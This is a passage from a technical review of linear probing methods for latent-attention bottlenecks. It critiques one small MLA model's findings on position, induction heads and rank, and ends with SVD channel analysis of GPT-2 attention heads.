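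The corrected ratio is unstable when the uncompressed vector scores close to chance. If the uncompressed vector scores 0.52, the latent scores 0.51 and chance is 0.50, retention is 50%, but a one-point error in the latent's accuracy could move it to 0% or 100%. S and colleagues, who report raw retention, warn in a footnote that the ratio misleads when the baseline is weak, and they recommend giving more weight to absolute accuracy. Any ratio should appear with both accuracies and the chance level, and should preferably be omitted if the uncompressed vector is not clearly above chance.

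A value well above 100% probably means that the wider probe, the one on $x_t$, has overfitted. Apart from the effect of the normalization, a linear probe on $x_t$ can do anything that a linear probe on the latent can.

### Rare labels

Suppose only 5% of tokens have the property. A probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. If both probes do this, raw retention is 100%, and so is corrected retention with chance set at 50%, even though neither probe detects any token with the property. If chance is instead set at the majority-class rate of 95%, corrected retention becomes zero divided by zero, which at least shows that neither probe has any above-chance accuracy to compare.

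The problem remains even when the probe on the uncompressed vector works. Suppose it detects 60% of the rare tokens and classifies 99% of the others correctly, while the probe on the latent still always predicts "no". Their accuracies are 97% and 95%, so raw retention is 98%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, is 79.5% for the uncompressed vector and 50% for the latent. Since 50% is chance level, the corrected retention is zero.

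Balanced accuracy can also miss information, because it depends on the probe's threshold for predicting "yes". For example, suppose the latent contains a cue that is present for 10% of tokens, and 40% of tokens with the cue have the property, compared with about 1% of those without it. A well-trained probe never gives "yes" a probability above one half, so with a threshold of one half it always predicts "no" and its balanced accuracy is 50%, even though the cue makes the property about 40 times as likely.

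One solution is to give the rare class more weight in training, so that both classes count equally. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, trains its linear probes this way. In the example, the weighted probe would predict "yes" whenever the cue was present and reach a balanced accuracy of 87%.

Another is to compare cross-entropy, the probe's average loss, instead of counting right answers. Let $H_0$ be the loss of a predictor that knows only how common each class is, and let $L_x$ and $L_c$ be the losses of the two probes on held-out tokens. The retained share of usable information is then

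$$R_{\mathrm{info}} = \frac{H_0 - L_c}{H_0 - L_x}$$

A probe that only reproduces the class frequencies scores zero, so this formula already corrects for chance. For a label that applies to 5% of tokens, $H_0$ is 0.286 bits. The cue reduces the loss to 0.176 bits, so the latent has 0.11 bits of usable information that does not show up in the unweighted accuracies. But cross-entropy penalizes overconfidence heavily, and an overfitted probe can have a loss above $H_0$, so regularisation strength matters more than it does for accuracy.

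### Probes of different widths

A linear probe on 512 numbers has about four times as many parameters as one on 128, so it can fit more accidental patterns in the training tokens and memorise more words, which is the problem that control tasks measure. This may raise or lower its score on held-out text.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, say that extra parameters give higher-dimensional inputs an "unfair advantage" in comparisons of sentence vectors. They built sentence vectors by pooling pre-trained word vectors of 300 numbers, either directly or after expanding each one to 4,096 numbers with an untrained random matrix. The expansion raised accuracy at classifying questions by type from 81.5% to 88.8%, and at detecting which of 1,000 words a sentence contained from 87.5% to 97.1%.

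Some of these gains may come from non-linear pooling, which can create new functions of the words, rather than from the classifier's size. Still, the experiment shows that a difference between a narrow vector and a wide one need not come from anything learned in training. Accuracy usually kept rising as width increased further, though on some tasks it eventually fell, probably because of overfitting.

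A narrow bottleneck can keep everything a linear classifier uses to detect a single property. A linear classifier for $K$ classes depends on at most $K - 1$ directions of its input, because only differences between class scores matter, and a projection can keep all of those directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives an example from a study of reasoning and memorisation, in which projections to a single dimension performed essentially as well as a probe on all 1,024. High retention of a yes-or-no property in a 128-dimensional latent is therefore unremarkable by itself. But a down-projection has to preserve many properties at once, so the useful comparison is with other projections of the same width.

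### Four baselines

The simplest comparison is to replace the trained down-projection with a random $128 \times 512$ matrix, apply the same normalization and train a new probe. Suppose the means of two classes are four standard deviations apart and the noise is the same in all 512 directions. The best boundary lies two standard deviations from each mean and classifies 97.7% of tokens correctly. A random 128-dimensional subspace keeps on average a quarter of the squared distance between the means, or half the distance. The best boundary is then one standard deviation from each mean, and accuracy falls to 84.1%.

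The chance-corrected retention is $34.1/47.7$, or 72%. A trained bottleneck with this retention would keep the property no better than a random matrix. But the figure depends on the noise. If all the inputs lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, a random projection to 128 dimensions would almost certainly keep everything a linear probe could detect. The baseline therefore has to use the model's own vectors, with several random matrices to show how much the result varies.

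One variant of the probe comparison applies a random rotation to $x_t$ before the trained down-projection. The rotation preserves the projection's singular values but randomizes which directions of $x_t$ it keeps. This separates the effect of which directions the projection keeps from the effect of how unequally it scales them.

**The top principal components.** The first 128 principal components of $x_t$ hold as much of its variance as any 128 directions can. If a probe does better on the latent than on these components, the down-projection transmits useful directions that have little variance. If the probe does worse, the down-projection loses information about the property that PCA would have kept. The components should come from the training passages only. They may still leave out much of the variance. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the first 128 components of a 10,752-dimensional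 probe input held only 52.7% of the variance at one layer.

Probes can succeed on untrained networks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports that the untrained layers of a small image network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe on a randomly initialized BERT that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that such results can occur because a random network can preserve structure already in its input.

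For a bottleneck, the researcher should compute both accuracy and retention in the untrained model, because random weights also change the uncompressed vector. Resetting only part of the model is a narrower test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partial resets among several possible baselines, along with partly trained models. Resetting only the down-projection gives the random-projection baseline.

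Testing the probes on text that differs from their training data may also help. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, random networks had to be much wider to match trained ones on inputs outside the probe's training range than on inputs within it.

Many labels can be predicted from the word alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a classifier based only on weighted word counts as the baseline for one of its probes, and requires the probe to beat it by at least 10 percentage points. For part of speech, a comparable baseline is a table that gives each word its most common tag in the training passages.

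Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing* that subtracting this floor from the probe's score can mislead. A vector might encode part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on that vector would score below the table, and the difference would be negative even though the vector contains exactly the information the table lacks. They instead train one probe on the word's vector alone and another on the word's vector joined to the one under study. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the vector under study adds.

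The method extends naturally to a bottleneck. The following invented losses are for a property with 2 bits of uncertainty:

| Input to the probe | Remaining loss (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Uncompressed vector | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Latent | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Word and uncompressed vector | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Word and latent | 0.12 | 1.88 |

The uncompressed vector adds 0.20 bits of usable information to what the word alone provides, and the latent adds 0.18, so the bottleneck keeps 90% of what the context contributes. The latent retains $1.10/1.90$, or 58%, of the total usable information, which is less than the word alone provides, because most of what the bottleneck loses is the identity of the word.

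Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in ELMo. With the subtraction method, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits of information about coarse part-of-speech tags beyond the word vectors, and the second had 0.16. With the joined vectors, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent decline between layers therefore came from the loss of word information rather than the loss of information added by context.

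Together, the baselines distinguish several explanations of the same retention figure:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Latent matches the random projection, and both score below the uncompressed vector | The loss is typical for this width, with no sign that training selected for or against the property |
| Latent beats the random projection and matches the principal components | The latent keeps the property, but its high variance may be the reason |
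| Latent beats both | The down-projection transmits the property better than its variance would predict |
| Latent scores below the random projection | Training made the property harder to read than a typical projection would |
| Retention is the same in the untrained model | The architecture and the link between words and labels may explain it |
| The word alone predicts as well as the word and latent together | The latent adds nothing about the property that a linear probe can use |

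A claim that a model has learned to discard a property requires the fourth result. Lower probe accuracy on the latent than on the uncompressed vector is not enough, because nearly any projection to a quarter of the width would cause it.

### Probing the discarded component

A more direct test is to look for the property in what the down-projection removes. If $W$ is the down-projection and its rows are linearly independent, the discarded component $x_n$ of an input and the remaining part $x_r$ are

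$$x_r = W^\top \left(W W^\top\right)^{-1} W x, \qquad x_n = x - x_r$$

The researcher trains separate probes on $x$, $x_r$, $x_n$ and the latent. The probe on $x_r$ is a useful check because $x_r$ and $Wx$ can each be computed linearly from the other. If a probe can read a property from $x_r$ but not from the latent, the property was not lost to the null space, so either $W$ transmits it too weakly for a regularised probe to detect or the normalization has disturbed it.

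Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues ran this test on image models in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022). The models learn to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. During training, a small network called a projection head compresses the model's 2,048-dimensional vector, and the training objective applies only to the compressed version. Developers then remove the head and use the full vector. When the head was linear, linear classifiers did best on the full vector. They did almost as well on the component of the vector that the head discards, and on every dataset except ImageNet they did better on that component than on the head's output.

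This result is hard to interpret because differences in width could explain much of it. On the datasets where the discarded component did better, the head's output had 128 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,920 for the discarded component. On ImageNet, where the head's output did better, it had 2,048 dimensions.

In the earlier example of two classes in 512 dimensions, a probe reaches 84% accuracy on the part that a random projection to 128 dimensions keeps. It reaches 96% on the discarded part, because those 384 dimensions contain three quarters of the squared distance between the means. So a probe can do very well on the discarded component even when the projection is chosen without regard to the classes. Randomly reducing $x_n$ to 128 dimensions makes the comparison fair, and in this example both parts would then give 84%.

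If a linear probe can read the property only from $x_r$, the down-projection keeps it. If a probe can read it only from $x_n$, it can't be read linearly from the latent. The cases where it can be read from both components or from neither need more explanation.

Probes may recover the same property from both the latent and the discarded component because the input encodes it redundantly. For example, if the input vector is $(y, y)$ and the down-projection keeps only the first coordinate, probes can recover the label $y$ perfectly from either one. Finding a property in the discarded component therefore does not show that the latent lacks it.

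A probe on the full vector can succeed even when the probes on the latent and the discarded component both fail. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $u$ be unrelated Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, and let the input be $(u + y,\ u)$. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $y$ exactly. If the down-projection reads only the first coordinate, a probe on the latent is right 54% of the time, and a probe on the discarded component is right 50% of the time. The two parts encode $y$ jointly, so the bottleneck destroys almost all access to it even though $y$ can't be read from the discarded component alone.

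There is no general reason to expect a readable copy in the discarded component. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes the same split at a model's final layer and cautions that the component the output ignores may contain no further information about the task, or none that linear probes can detect. A readable copy is more likely in an attention layer, because the residual stream carries the discarded component past the layer, so training can store information there for later layers to use.

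### Seeds and confidence intervals

Scores for probes before and after the bottleneck may differ by only a few percentage points, so comparing them requires an estimate of uncertainty. *Probing with Noise* (2022) retrains each probe 50 times with different random seeds and compares 99% confidence intervals for the average scores. These intervals account for randomness in the probes and in the noise that the experiments add, but not for the choice of text. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which probes how models encode the order of items in a list, draws new training and test prompts and refits the probe for each of eight repeats. Its standard deviation across repeats therefore reflects both the choice of text and the fitting of the probe.

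Tokens from the same passage are not independent. With 2,560 test tokens and 90% accuracy, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points. If the tokens come from 20 passages of 128 and the probe's errors within a passage have a correlation of 0.05, the true standard error is about 1.6 points. A bootstrap can account for this correlation by resampling whole passages and recomputing both accuracies and their ratio each time. Because both probes are tested on the same passages, the bootstrap also gives an interval for the difference between their accuracies, which is more informative than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

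For random projections, the researcher can count the number $b$ of $B$ draws whose scores are at least as far from the average draw's score as the trained latent's score is. The p-value is $(b + 1)/(B + 1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 200 random directions, matched for variance, as controls when it removes a direction found by a probe. With 200 controls, the p-value can be as low as 0.005.

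None of this accounts for randomness in training the language model. A second training run could produce a down-projection that keeps different information, so supporting a general claim about MLA requires testing several trained models.

### A protocol

No published study of attention latents appears to have used this full set of comparisons. S and colleagues probe the latent and the residual stream of one trained model, but report no comparison with a random projection, principal components, an untrained model or a token-only baseline. They also report no confidence intervals and no probe of the discarded component. The following protocol therefore draws on work on sentence vectors, word-level probes and image models, and nobody has validated it as a whole on MLA.

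1. Record $x_t$ and $c_t$ for the same tokens, and assign whole passages to training or testing.
2. Standardize both sets of vectors and choose each probe's regularisation separately, using only the training passages.
3. Report balanced accuracy, cross-entropy and the chance level for both probes. Compute corrected retention only if the uncompressed vector is clearly above chance.
4. Run a control task on both vectors.
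5. Repeat the latent's probe on at least 19 random projections and on the top principal components, all at the latent's width, and repeat the whole comparison in an untrained model.
6. Add the word's own vector to both inputs and measure what each contributes beyond it.
7. Probe $x_r$ and $x_n$, reduce $x_n$ to the latent's width, and compare the results with those from random splits.
8. Resample passages to obtain confidence intervals for every difference and ratio, and repeat the analysis with several probe seeds and, if possible, several trained models.

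## What one small latent-attention model kept and lost

S and colleagues' 114-million-parameter transformer appears to be the only MLA model whose latents researchers have examined with both SVD and linear probes. They conclude that the latent keeps content and discards position, that the model needs less than half of the latent's width, and that the bottleneck matters most at layer 15. They also found all of the model's induction heads, which continue repeated text, in layer 12. Their measurements support some of these claims but don't settle whether the latent discards position.

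### The model

The model has 24 layers with 8 heads each. It uses a 256-dimensional latent for queries and the 128-dimensional one for keys and values. S and colleagues first trained it for 16,500 steps on web text (60%), source code (25%) and mathematical text (15%). They then trained it for 7,200 steps on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, until it reached a perplexity of 4.3. This means its average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice between 4.3 equally likely tokens. They made all their measurements by running this final version on similar stories.

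They report that MLA reduces the memory for keys and values by 81%, which is hard to derive from the dimensions they give. Standard attention would store 8 × 64 × 2 = 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, with one shared positional key, which would store 128 + 16 = 144 numbers, a saving of 86%. A separate rotary key for each head, as in S and colleagues' equations, would raise this to 256 numbers, a saving of 75%. A saving of 81% would mean about 192 numbers, which fits neither design, so it is unclear how much of each key bypasses the latent.

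### Concentration in the weights

S and colleagues decomposed the down-projection of every layer and counted the singular values needed to reach 99% of the energy. The average was 58.8 of 128, or 46%. The count was lowest at layer 6, with 44, and peaked at layers 7, 11 and 15, with 85, 79 and 88. Reaching 90% of the energy took about 17 singular values on average.

They give no random baseline, but the Marchenko–Pastur law supplies one for matrices of the same shapes:

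| Down-projection | Share of energy | Trained, average over layers | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values (128 × 512) | 90% | about 17 | about 98 |
| Keys and values (128 × 512) | 99% | 58.8 | about 124 |
| Queries (256 × 512) | 99% | 99.0 | about 238 |

The trained weights are far more concentrated than random ones, but this does not show that more than half of the latent is unused. In a layer with the average counts, the top 17 directions hold 90% of the energy and the bottom 69 hold 1%, so a typical weak direction transmits its input about one nineteenth as strongly as a typical strong one. If the inputs vary 19 times as much along the weak direction, it contributes just as much variance to the latent. The up-projections can also amplify weak signals. Decomposing the latents would show how much of the width they use, but S and colleagues decomposed only the weights.

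They also describe a trade-off between the two down-projections. At layer 15, where the key-value rank is highest, the query rank is at its lowest, 41 of 256. They suggest that a layer that needs more capacity for keys and values needs less for queries. However, layer 15 is their only example, and they don't report a correlation across the 24 layers.

They propose keeping 128 dimensions in important layers, such as 13 to 19, and using 64 in others, such as 0 to 6. They estimate that this would save about 30% more memory with little effect on performance. Halving the dimensions in layers 0 to 6 alone would save only 15% of the memory for latents. Halving them in every layer outside 13 to 19 except layers 7 and 11, whose ranks are above 64, would save 31%. The saving is possible, but they didn't train or test such a model, so the effect on performance is unknown.

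*SlimKV* (Teng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that unequal widths across layers can work. The method summarizes stretches of text in "beacon" tokens and stores low-rank keys and values for those tokens. It sets each layer's rank using the singular values of the original model's weights, with a minimum of half the average rank because the singular values alone can give some layers too few dimensions to train well. On LongBench, a test of long-text tasks, the compressed models kept over 96% of the original score at four- and eightfold compression. They reached this only after the narrower projections were trained, so the result doesn't support truncating a finished model without further training.

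*Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models* (2025) compares latent widths of the full head size, half of it and a quarter of it. But in its equations each head has its own latents, one for keys and one for values, so the results may not apply to models where all heads share one latent.

An earlier spectral study of MLA shows how much conclusions about rank can depend on the measure. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, trained 130-million-parameter models with standard attention and two forms of MLA. In the form with a separate, shared rotary key, outliers held less than 30% of the energy on average, compared with nearly 70% for standard attention. Jha and Reagen take this as evidence that the shared key prevents rank collapse. But that model's stable rank was only about 5, while standard attention had 12 and the other form of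 MLA had 45.

Their results are also difficult to compare with S and colleagues' because they analysed $W_Q W_K^\top$, where each matrix has one row per output dimension, while attention scores depend on $W_Q^\top W_K$. Their threshold for outliers is questionable because the Marchenko–Pastur limits apply to a single random matrix rather than a product of two.

### What the probes recovered

S and colleagues trained probes for five properties at eight layers. At layer 12 they obtained the following accuracies:

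| Property | Classes | Latent | Residual stream | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 2 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Part of speech | 7 | 89.1% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Identity of the token | 32,768 | 73.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| Position, in 16 bins | 16 | 21.7% | 37.2% | 58.3% |
| Identity of the next token | 32,768 | 19.7% | 40.1% | 49.2% |

They emphasize the contrast between the first and fourth rows. Across the eight layers, retention of the character label ranged from 99.0% to 100.3%, although their abstract gives 98%. Accuracy in predicting position from the latent was 13% to 22%, which they describe as near chance. They conclude that the model has learned to use the separation built into MLA, with content in the latent and position in the rotary keys.

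The other rows show that the latent also loses content. The error rate for part of speech more than quadruples, from 2.5% to 10.9%, even though retention is 91.3%. For the token's own identity, words missing from the training set cannot explain the gap, because accuracy on the residual stream is 96.5%, which requires nearly all the validation words to have occurred in training.

The latent preserves part of speech better than word identity. Probes on the latent identify the part of speech correctly for 89.1% of tokens and the word for 73.4%. So for at least 15.7% of tokens, the probes get the part of speech right but the word wrong, which accounts for more than half of the word errors.

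Retention of the token's identity was 93.5% at layer 0, 35.2% at layer 20 and 84.1% at layer 23. S and colleagues suggest that the last layer recovers the token's identity because the model needs it to predict the next token. This explanation is weak because the output has to identify the next token, not the current one. They also report only ratios for these layers, so a lower score on the residual stream may account for part of the apparent recovery.

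### Characters and rare labels

The result for characters could be an artefact of how rare they are. S and colleagues do not report the share of tokens with this label. If it is 4.5%, or about six tokens in each passage of 128, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95.5% of the time. That share is plausible for a children's story. Such a probe would also have almost the same accuracy at every layer, as they found.

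If characters instead made up 20% of the tokens, 95.5% accuracy would mean that both probes found at least 77% of the characters, and the latent would clearly encode the label. S and colleagues link to their code, so a reader could settle the question by counting the labels or computing balanced accuracy.

Even then, the finding would not show that the latent tracks characters through a story, because recognising names may be enough to produce it. Retention was just as high at layer 0, where no attention layer has yet added context and the latent depends only on the current token.

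### Position is readable, but the source is unclear

Describing the position result as near chance understates it. If the 2,560 validation tokens were independent, the latent's accuracy at layer 12 would be this many standard errors above guessing:

$$\frac{0.217 - 0.0625}{\sqrt{0.0625 \times 0.9375 / 2560}} \approx 32$$

Tokens in the same passage are not independent, but even if the standard error were three times as large, the gap would be over ten standard errors. The lowest accuracy at any measured layer, 13%, is about 14 of the original standard errors above chance.

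Retention of position, corrected for chance, is $15.45/30.95$, or about 50%. Raw retention for the next token is 49.2%, and correcting for chance would lower it. By this measure, the latent keeps information about position about as well as information about the next token, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it keeps content and discards position.

The 50% figure may be an overestimate for two reasons. Layer 12 is close to the top of the range for position. The probe on the residual stream may also have overfitted and scored lower than it could have, because it had 8,208 parameters and only 10,240 training tokens.

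Accuracy on 16 bins is also a poor measure of how precisely the latent encodes position. A probe that identifies $k$ bins perfectly and guesses evenly among the rest has an expected accuracy of $(k+1)/16$. It would reach 12.5% by identifying only the first bin, which covers the first eight tokens of each passage, and 25% by identifying three bins. An accuracy of 21.7% could therefore come from identifying positions well near the start of the passage and not at all elsewhere, or from identifying them roughly throughout. The average distance between predicted and true positions, or the accuracy for each bin, would distinguish these cases.

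Wording may explain much of the positional signal. In a model that uses only RoPE, the first layer's input contains no positional information, so a given word produces the same latent at layer 0 wherever it occurs. Layer 0 was among the measured layers, and none scored below 13%, so words alone must predict the position bin at least twice as well as guessing. This is plausible for stories with conventional openings. For example, *miniKimiK3*, a small public model that also uses a 128-dimensional latent, produces a story beginning "Once upon a time there was a little girl".

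The accuracy at layer 0 could be anywhere between 13% and 22%, so the 21.7% at layer 12 could reflect real positional information in the latent or come almost entirely from typical wording. Reporting layer 0 separately would give a first baseline, and starting passages at random points in a story would weaken the cue from openings. Showing that training selected against position would also require a comparison with random projections.

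### How position reaches the latent

The residual stream's accuracy of 37.2% is low partly because RoPE rotates only queries and keys and does not write position into the stream. Position can still reach the stream indirectly through the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one layer can recover absolute positions this way without any positional encoding. Suppose a head attends equally to all available tokens, and its value is 1 for the start-of-text token and 0 for every other token. Its output at position $t$ is then $1/t$, and a later computation can work out $t$ from that. Late positions are much harder to distinguish than early ones, because the outputs at positions 1 and 2 are 1 and 0.5, while those at positions 100 and 101 are 0.0100 and 0.0099.

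*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in trained models. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without positional encoding and used a non-linear probe to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023. The probe did no better than a random baseline at the first layer, but by the fourth layer it could estimate position. By the middle of the model, it did about as well as it did on a model with learned position vectors. Its predictions were most accurate near the beginning of the text.

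Researchers disagree about what the causal mask provides. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tested models on tasks where the important position was at the beginning or the end. Without positional encoding, the mask helped only at the beginning, which suggests a bias towards early tokens rather than a complete encoding of position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) suggests that the similarity between neighbouring tokens' vectors may be another cue.

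RoPE can also contribute indirectly, since a head that attends by distance can write the result into the residual stream. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) attributes the absolute position available to a head in a RoPE model to the causal mask and to information already in the stream. It estimates the mask's share by letting tokens in a trained model attend in both directions. Removing the mask can also change other activations, so the split is approximate.

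Position may also be useful as content. *Shifting Mechanisms* examines how 22 language models retrieve an item from a list, either by its place in the list or by its meaning. Retrieval by place was the most common mechanism in all 13 models with RoPE in every layer. Earlier work suggests that this mechanism relies on a label such as "third" stored with each item. A controlled comparison used smaller models in which layers that attend to the whole text alternate with layers that attend only to nearby tokens. The ratio of retrieval by place to retrieval by meaning was 0.40 with RoPE in every layer and 0.14 without RoPE in the whole-text layers. After further training on longer texts, the ratios fell to 0.27 and 0.13.

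None of these models uses MLA, but if an MLA model stored such labels, its heads could read them through the latent, because the labels would be part of the residual stream like any other content.

Teng and colleagues provide direct evidence that compressed vectors can carry order without rotation. They removed RoPE from the keys of their beacon tokens and reconstructed random sequences of 16,384 characters from the compressed vectors. Accuracy was far above guessing among the 46 possible characters, so the vectors must have held information about order as well as about which characters occurred. However, each beacon token summarizes a stretch of text, and storing order matters less for a latent that represents a single token. They also trained the model to work without rotated beacon keys.

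The rotary keys, for their part, are not purely positional. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025), each pair of rotated coordinates has a length $\mu$ and an angle $\phi$. A query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ then contribute

$$\mu_q\, \mu_k \cos\big((s - t)\,\theta + \phi_k - \phi_q\big)$$

to the attention score, where $\theta$ is the rotation per position. The lengths and angles depend on the tokens' content, so content affects both the strength of the match and the distance at which it is strongest. S and colleagues did not probe the rotary keys. Without that measurement, they can't show that content travels through one path and position through the other.

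Jha and Reagen found that removing MLA's positional path raised perplexity from 26.86 to 31.54. Their standard-attention model had a perplexity of 26.89. The latent and the causal mask together did not make up for the missing encoding, which fits S and colleagues' view that the model relies on the rotary keys for position. The result doesn't show that a latent used alongside rotary keys contains no positional information.

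### Induction heads in one layer

An induction head completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "Alice smiled" and later "Alice" again, the head attends from the second "Alice" to "smiled" and raises the probability of "smiled" as the next token. Normally, a previous-token head in an earlier layer first records at "smiled" that the token before it was "Alice", and the induction head then uses that record to find "smiled".

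S and colleagues scored all 192 heads on 50 story passages and detected five induction heads, all in layer 12, with scores from 0.194 to 0.250. The three strongest previous-token heads scored between 0.948 and 0.971. S and colleagues describe previous-token heads as forming in layers 1 to 5, but the second strongest is in layer 10.

S and colleagues suggest that the shared latent causes the five induction heads to cluster in one layer, because induction heads need coordinated keys and values. But a head in standard attention also computes its keys and values from one vector, and heads in different MLA layers don't have to share a latent. It is not clear why the need for coordination would put all five in the same layer. S and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with standard attention relies on earlier work with other models and data, so the clustering may have nothing to do with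 MLA.

The layer 12 probes from S and colleagues also miss the property most relevant to induction, because they test for the current and next tokens but not the previous one. To find "smiled", the head needs a key at that position that identifies the previous token, "Alice", and that information has to pass through either the latent or the rotary key. Probing both paths for the previous token would test more directly whether the bottleneck supports the induction heads.

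### The disruption score

To find the layers where the latent matters most, S and colleagues ran 100 examples with and without random noise added to the embeddings of three early tokens. For the latent at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they computed

$$D_{\ell,t} = \left(1 - \cos(c_{\ell,t},\, \tilde c_{\ell,t})\right) \max(0,\ p - \tilde p)$$

where $c$ and $\tilde c$ are the latents without and with noise, and $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the probabilities of the correct next token. They used five noise samples per example and scaled the results so that the highest-scoring layer had a score of 1. This was layer 15, which also has the highest key-value rank, so they call it a "semantic hub".

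The drop in probability is the same for every layer in a run, so the layers' scores differ only because their latents change by different amounts. A layer whose latent changed greatly but had no effect on the prediction could receive the highest score. S and colleagues acknowledge that the score is correlational and that a causal test would have to restore the original latents and measure the effect on the output. In one of their examples, noise did not lower the probability, so every layer scored zero even though the latents may have changed.

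Another problem is that the cosine can give a layer a low score because its latents share a large average, even if the informative part changes completely. Suppose all latents in a layer share a component of length 3, and two of them also have components of length 1 that are perpendicular to the shared one and to each other. Their cosine is 0.9, so the first factor is only 0.1. Without the shared component, the factor would be 1. Subtracting the average first would avoid this.

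The agreement between rank and disruption is weak evidence. Two unrelated measures would peak at the same one of 24 layers about 4% of the time, and many other patterns could have seemed meaningful. Layer 7 has nearly the same rank as layer 15 (85 compared with 88) but the lowest disruption score, 0.40. S and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that layer 7 compresses broadly but redundantly. Layer 11, the other rank peak, is in the group of layers with the lowest average disruption score.

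### Replication and matched models

S and colleagues present their work as a source of hypotheses and state many of its limits. They trained one model once, tested it only on simple stories and used only linear probes. They had no standard-attention model trained the same way for comparison, and their model is thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. They recommend repeating the analysis with two or three more random seeds, but no replication appears to have been published.

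*TinyLM Checkpoints* provides some of the models needed for a controlled comparison: four 275-million-parameter models that differ only in optimizer and in whether they use MLA or standard attention. With the AdamW optimizer, the MLA model averaged 44.11% on benchmarks and the standard one 43.62%. Running the same head analysis on both would show whether induction heads cluster only under MLA, although each version has only one training run.

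*codemindv2*, another public set of small models, offers a useful comparison for position. Its models are 512 dimensions wide and have 8 heads, as in S and colleagues' model, but only 12 layers. It includes versions with RoPE and with learned position vectors, which models normally add to the token embeddings:

| Attention | Perplexity with RoPE | Perplexity with learned positions |
|---|---|---|
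| Standard | 31.27 | 34.08 |
| MLA | 33.84 | 38.28 |

Replacing RoPE with learned positions raised perplexity by 2.8 for standard attention and 4.4 for MLA. One possible reason is that, without rotary keys, MLA must encode position in the latent, where it competes with content for space. With one run of each model, the difference could also be due to chance. Position probes on the two MLA models would help test the explanation. If the latent in the RoPE model lacks position information only because the rotary keys already supply it, the probes should score much higher on the model with learned positions.

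## Singular directions in the attention heads of small transformers

All heads in a layer share the down-projection that S and colleagues decomposed. Other researchers have decomposed the matrices of single heads, in models of 124 to 160 million parameters, and treated each singular direction as a narrow channel with its own function. This approach has found channels that clearly affect a model's predictions, but it assumes that the features a head uses are close to perpendicular, which cannot be tested by the decomposition.

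### Channels for matching and copying

SVD splits a head's query-key product $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ into paired directions, and it can do the same for the value-output product $W_O^{h} W_V$, which determines what the head writes. Here $W_O^{h}$ is the part of the output matrix that multiplies this head's output. The two decompositions are:

$$x_t^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_t)(v_k^\top x_j), \qquad W_O^{h} W_V\, x_j = \sum_k s_k\, p_k\, (r_k^\top x_j)$$

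Each term of the left-hand sum matches the direction $u_k$ in the querying token with the direction $v_k$ in the other token. If the querying token has a component of 2 along $u_k$, the other token has a component of 1.5 along $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is 3, the term adds 9 to the score before the usual scaling. It adds nothing if either component is zero. The terms of the right-hand sum determine what is copied from the attended token. Each one multiplies that token's component along $r_k$ by $s_k$ and adds the result to the residual stream along $p_k$.

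GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, a width of 768 and 144 attention heads. Each head has size 64, so it has at most 64 channels of each kind. In MLA, decomposing $W_O^{h} W_h^{UV}$ in the same way would show which directions of the latent a head copies from.

### Channels between heads in GPT-2

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses these channels to study how one head passes a signal to another in a later layer. Its main example is a known circuit in GPT-2 Small. After "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A mover head in layer 9 copies a name from the text to the output, and inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce the mover head's attention to the repeated name, "John".

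They started from a composition score that Elhage and others had proposed in 2021, which measures how much of what one head writes another can read. For whole heads the score was too noisy, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore scored each singular component separately. For a component that writes along the unit vector $p$ to the queries of a later head, the score simplifies to

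$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert \Omega^\top p \rVert}{\lVert \Omega \rVert_F}$$

The component's singular value cancels, so the score depends only on the direction in which the component writes. A random direction in 768 dimensions would score about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$.

In one inhibition head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the head's average. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component, and a head that detects repeated tokens used two. However, Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier in the key connection between a previous-token head and an induction head, so some connections between heads may need many channels.

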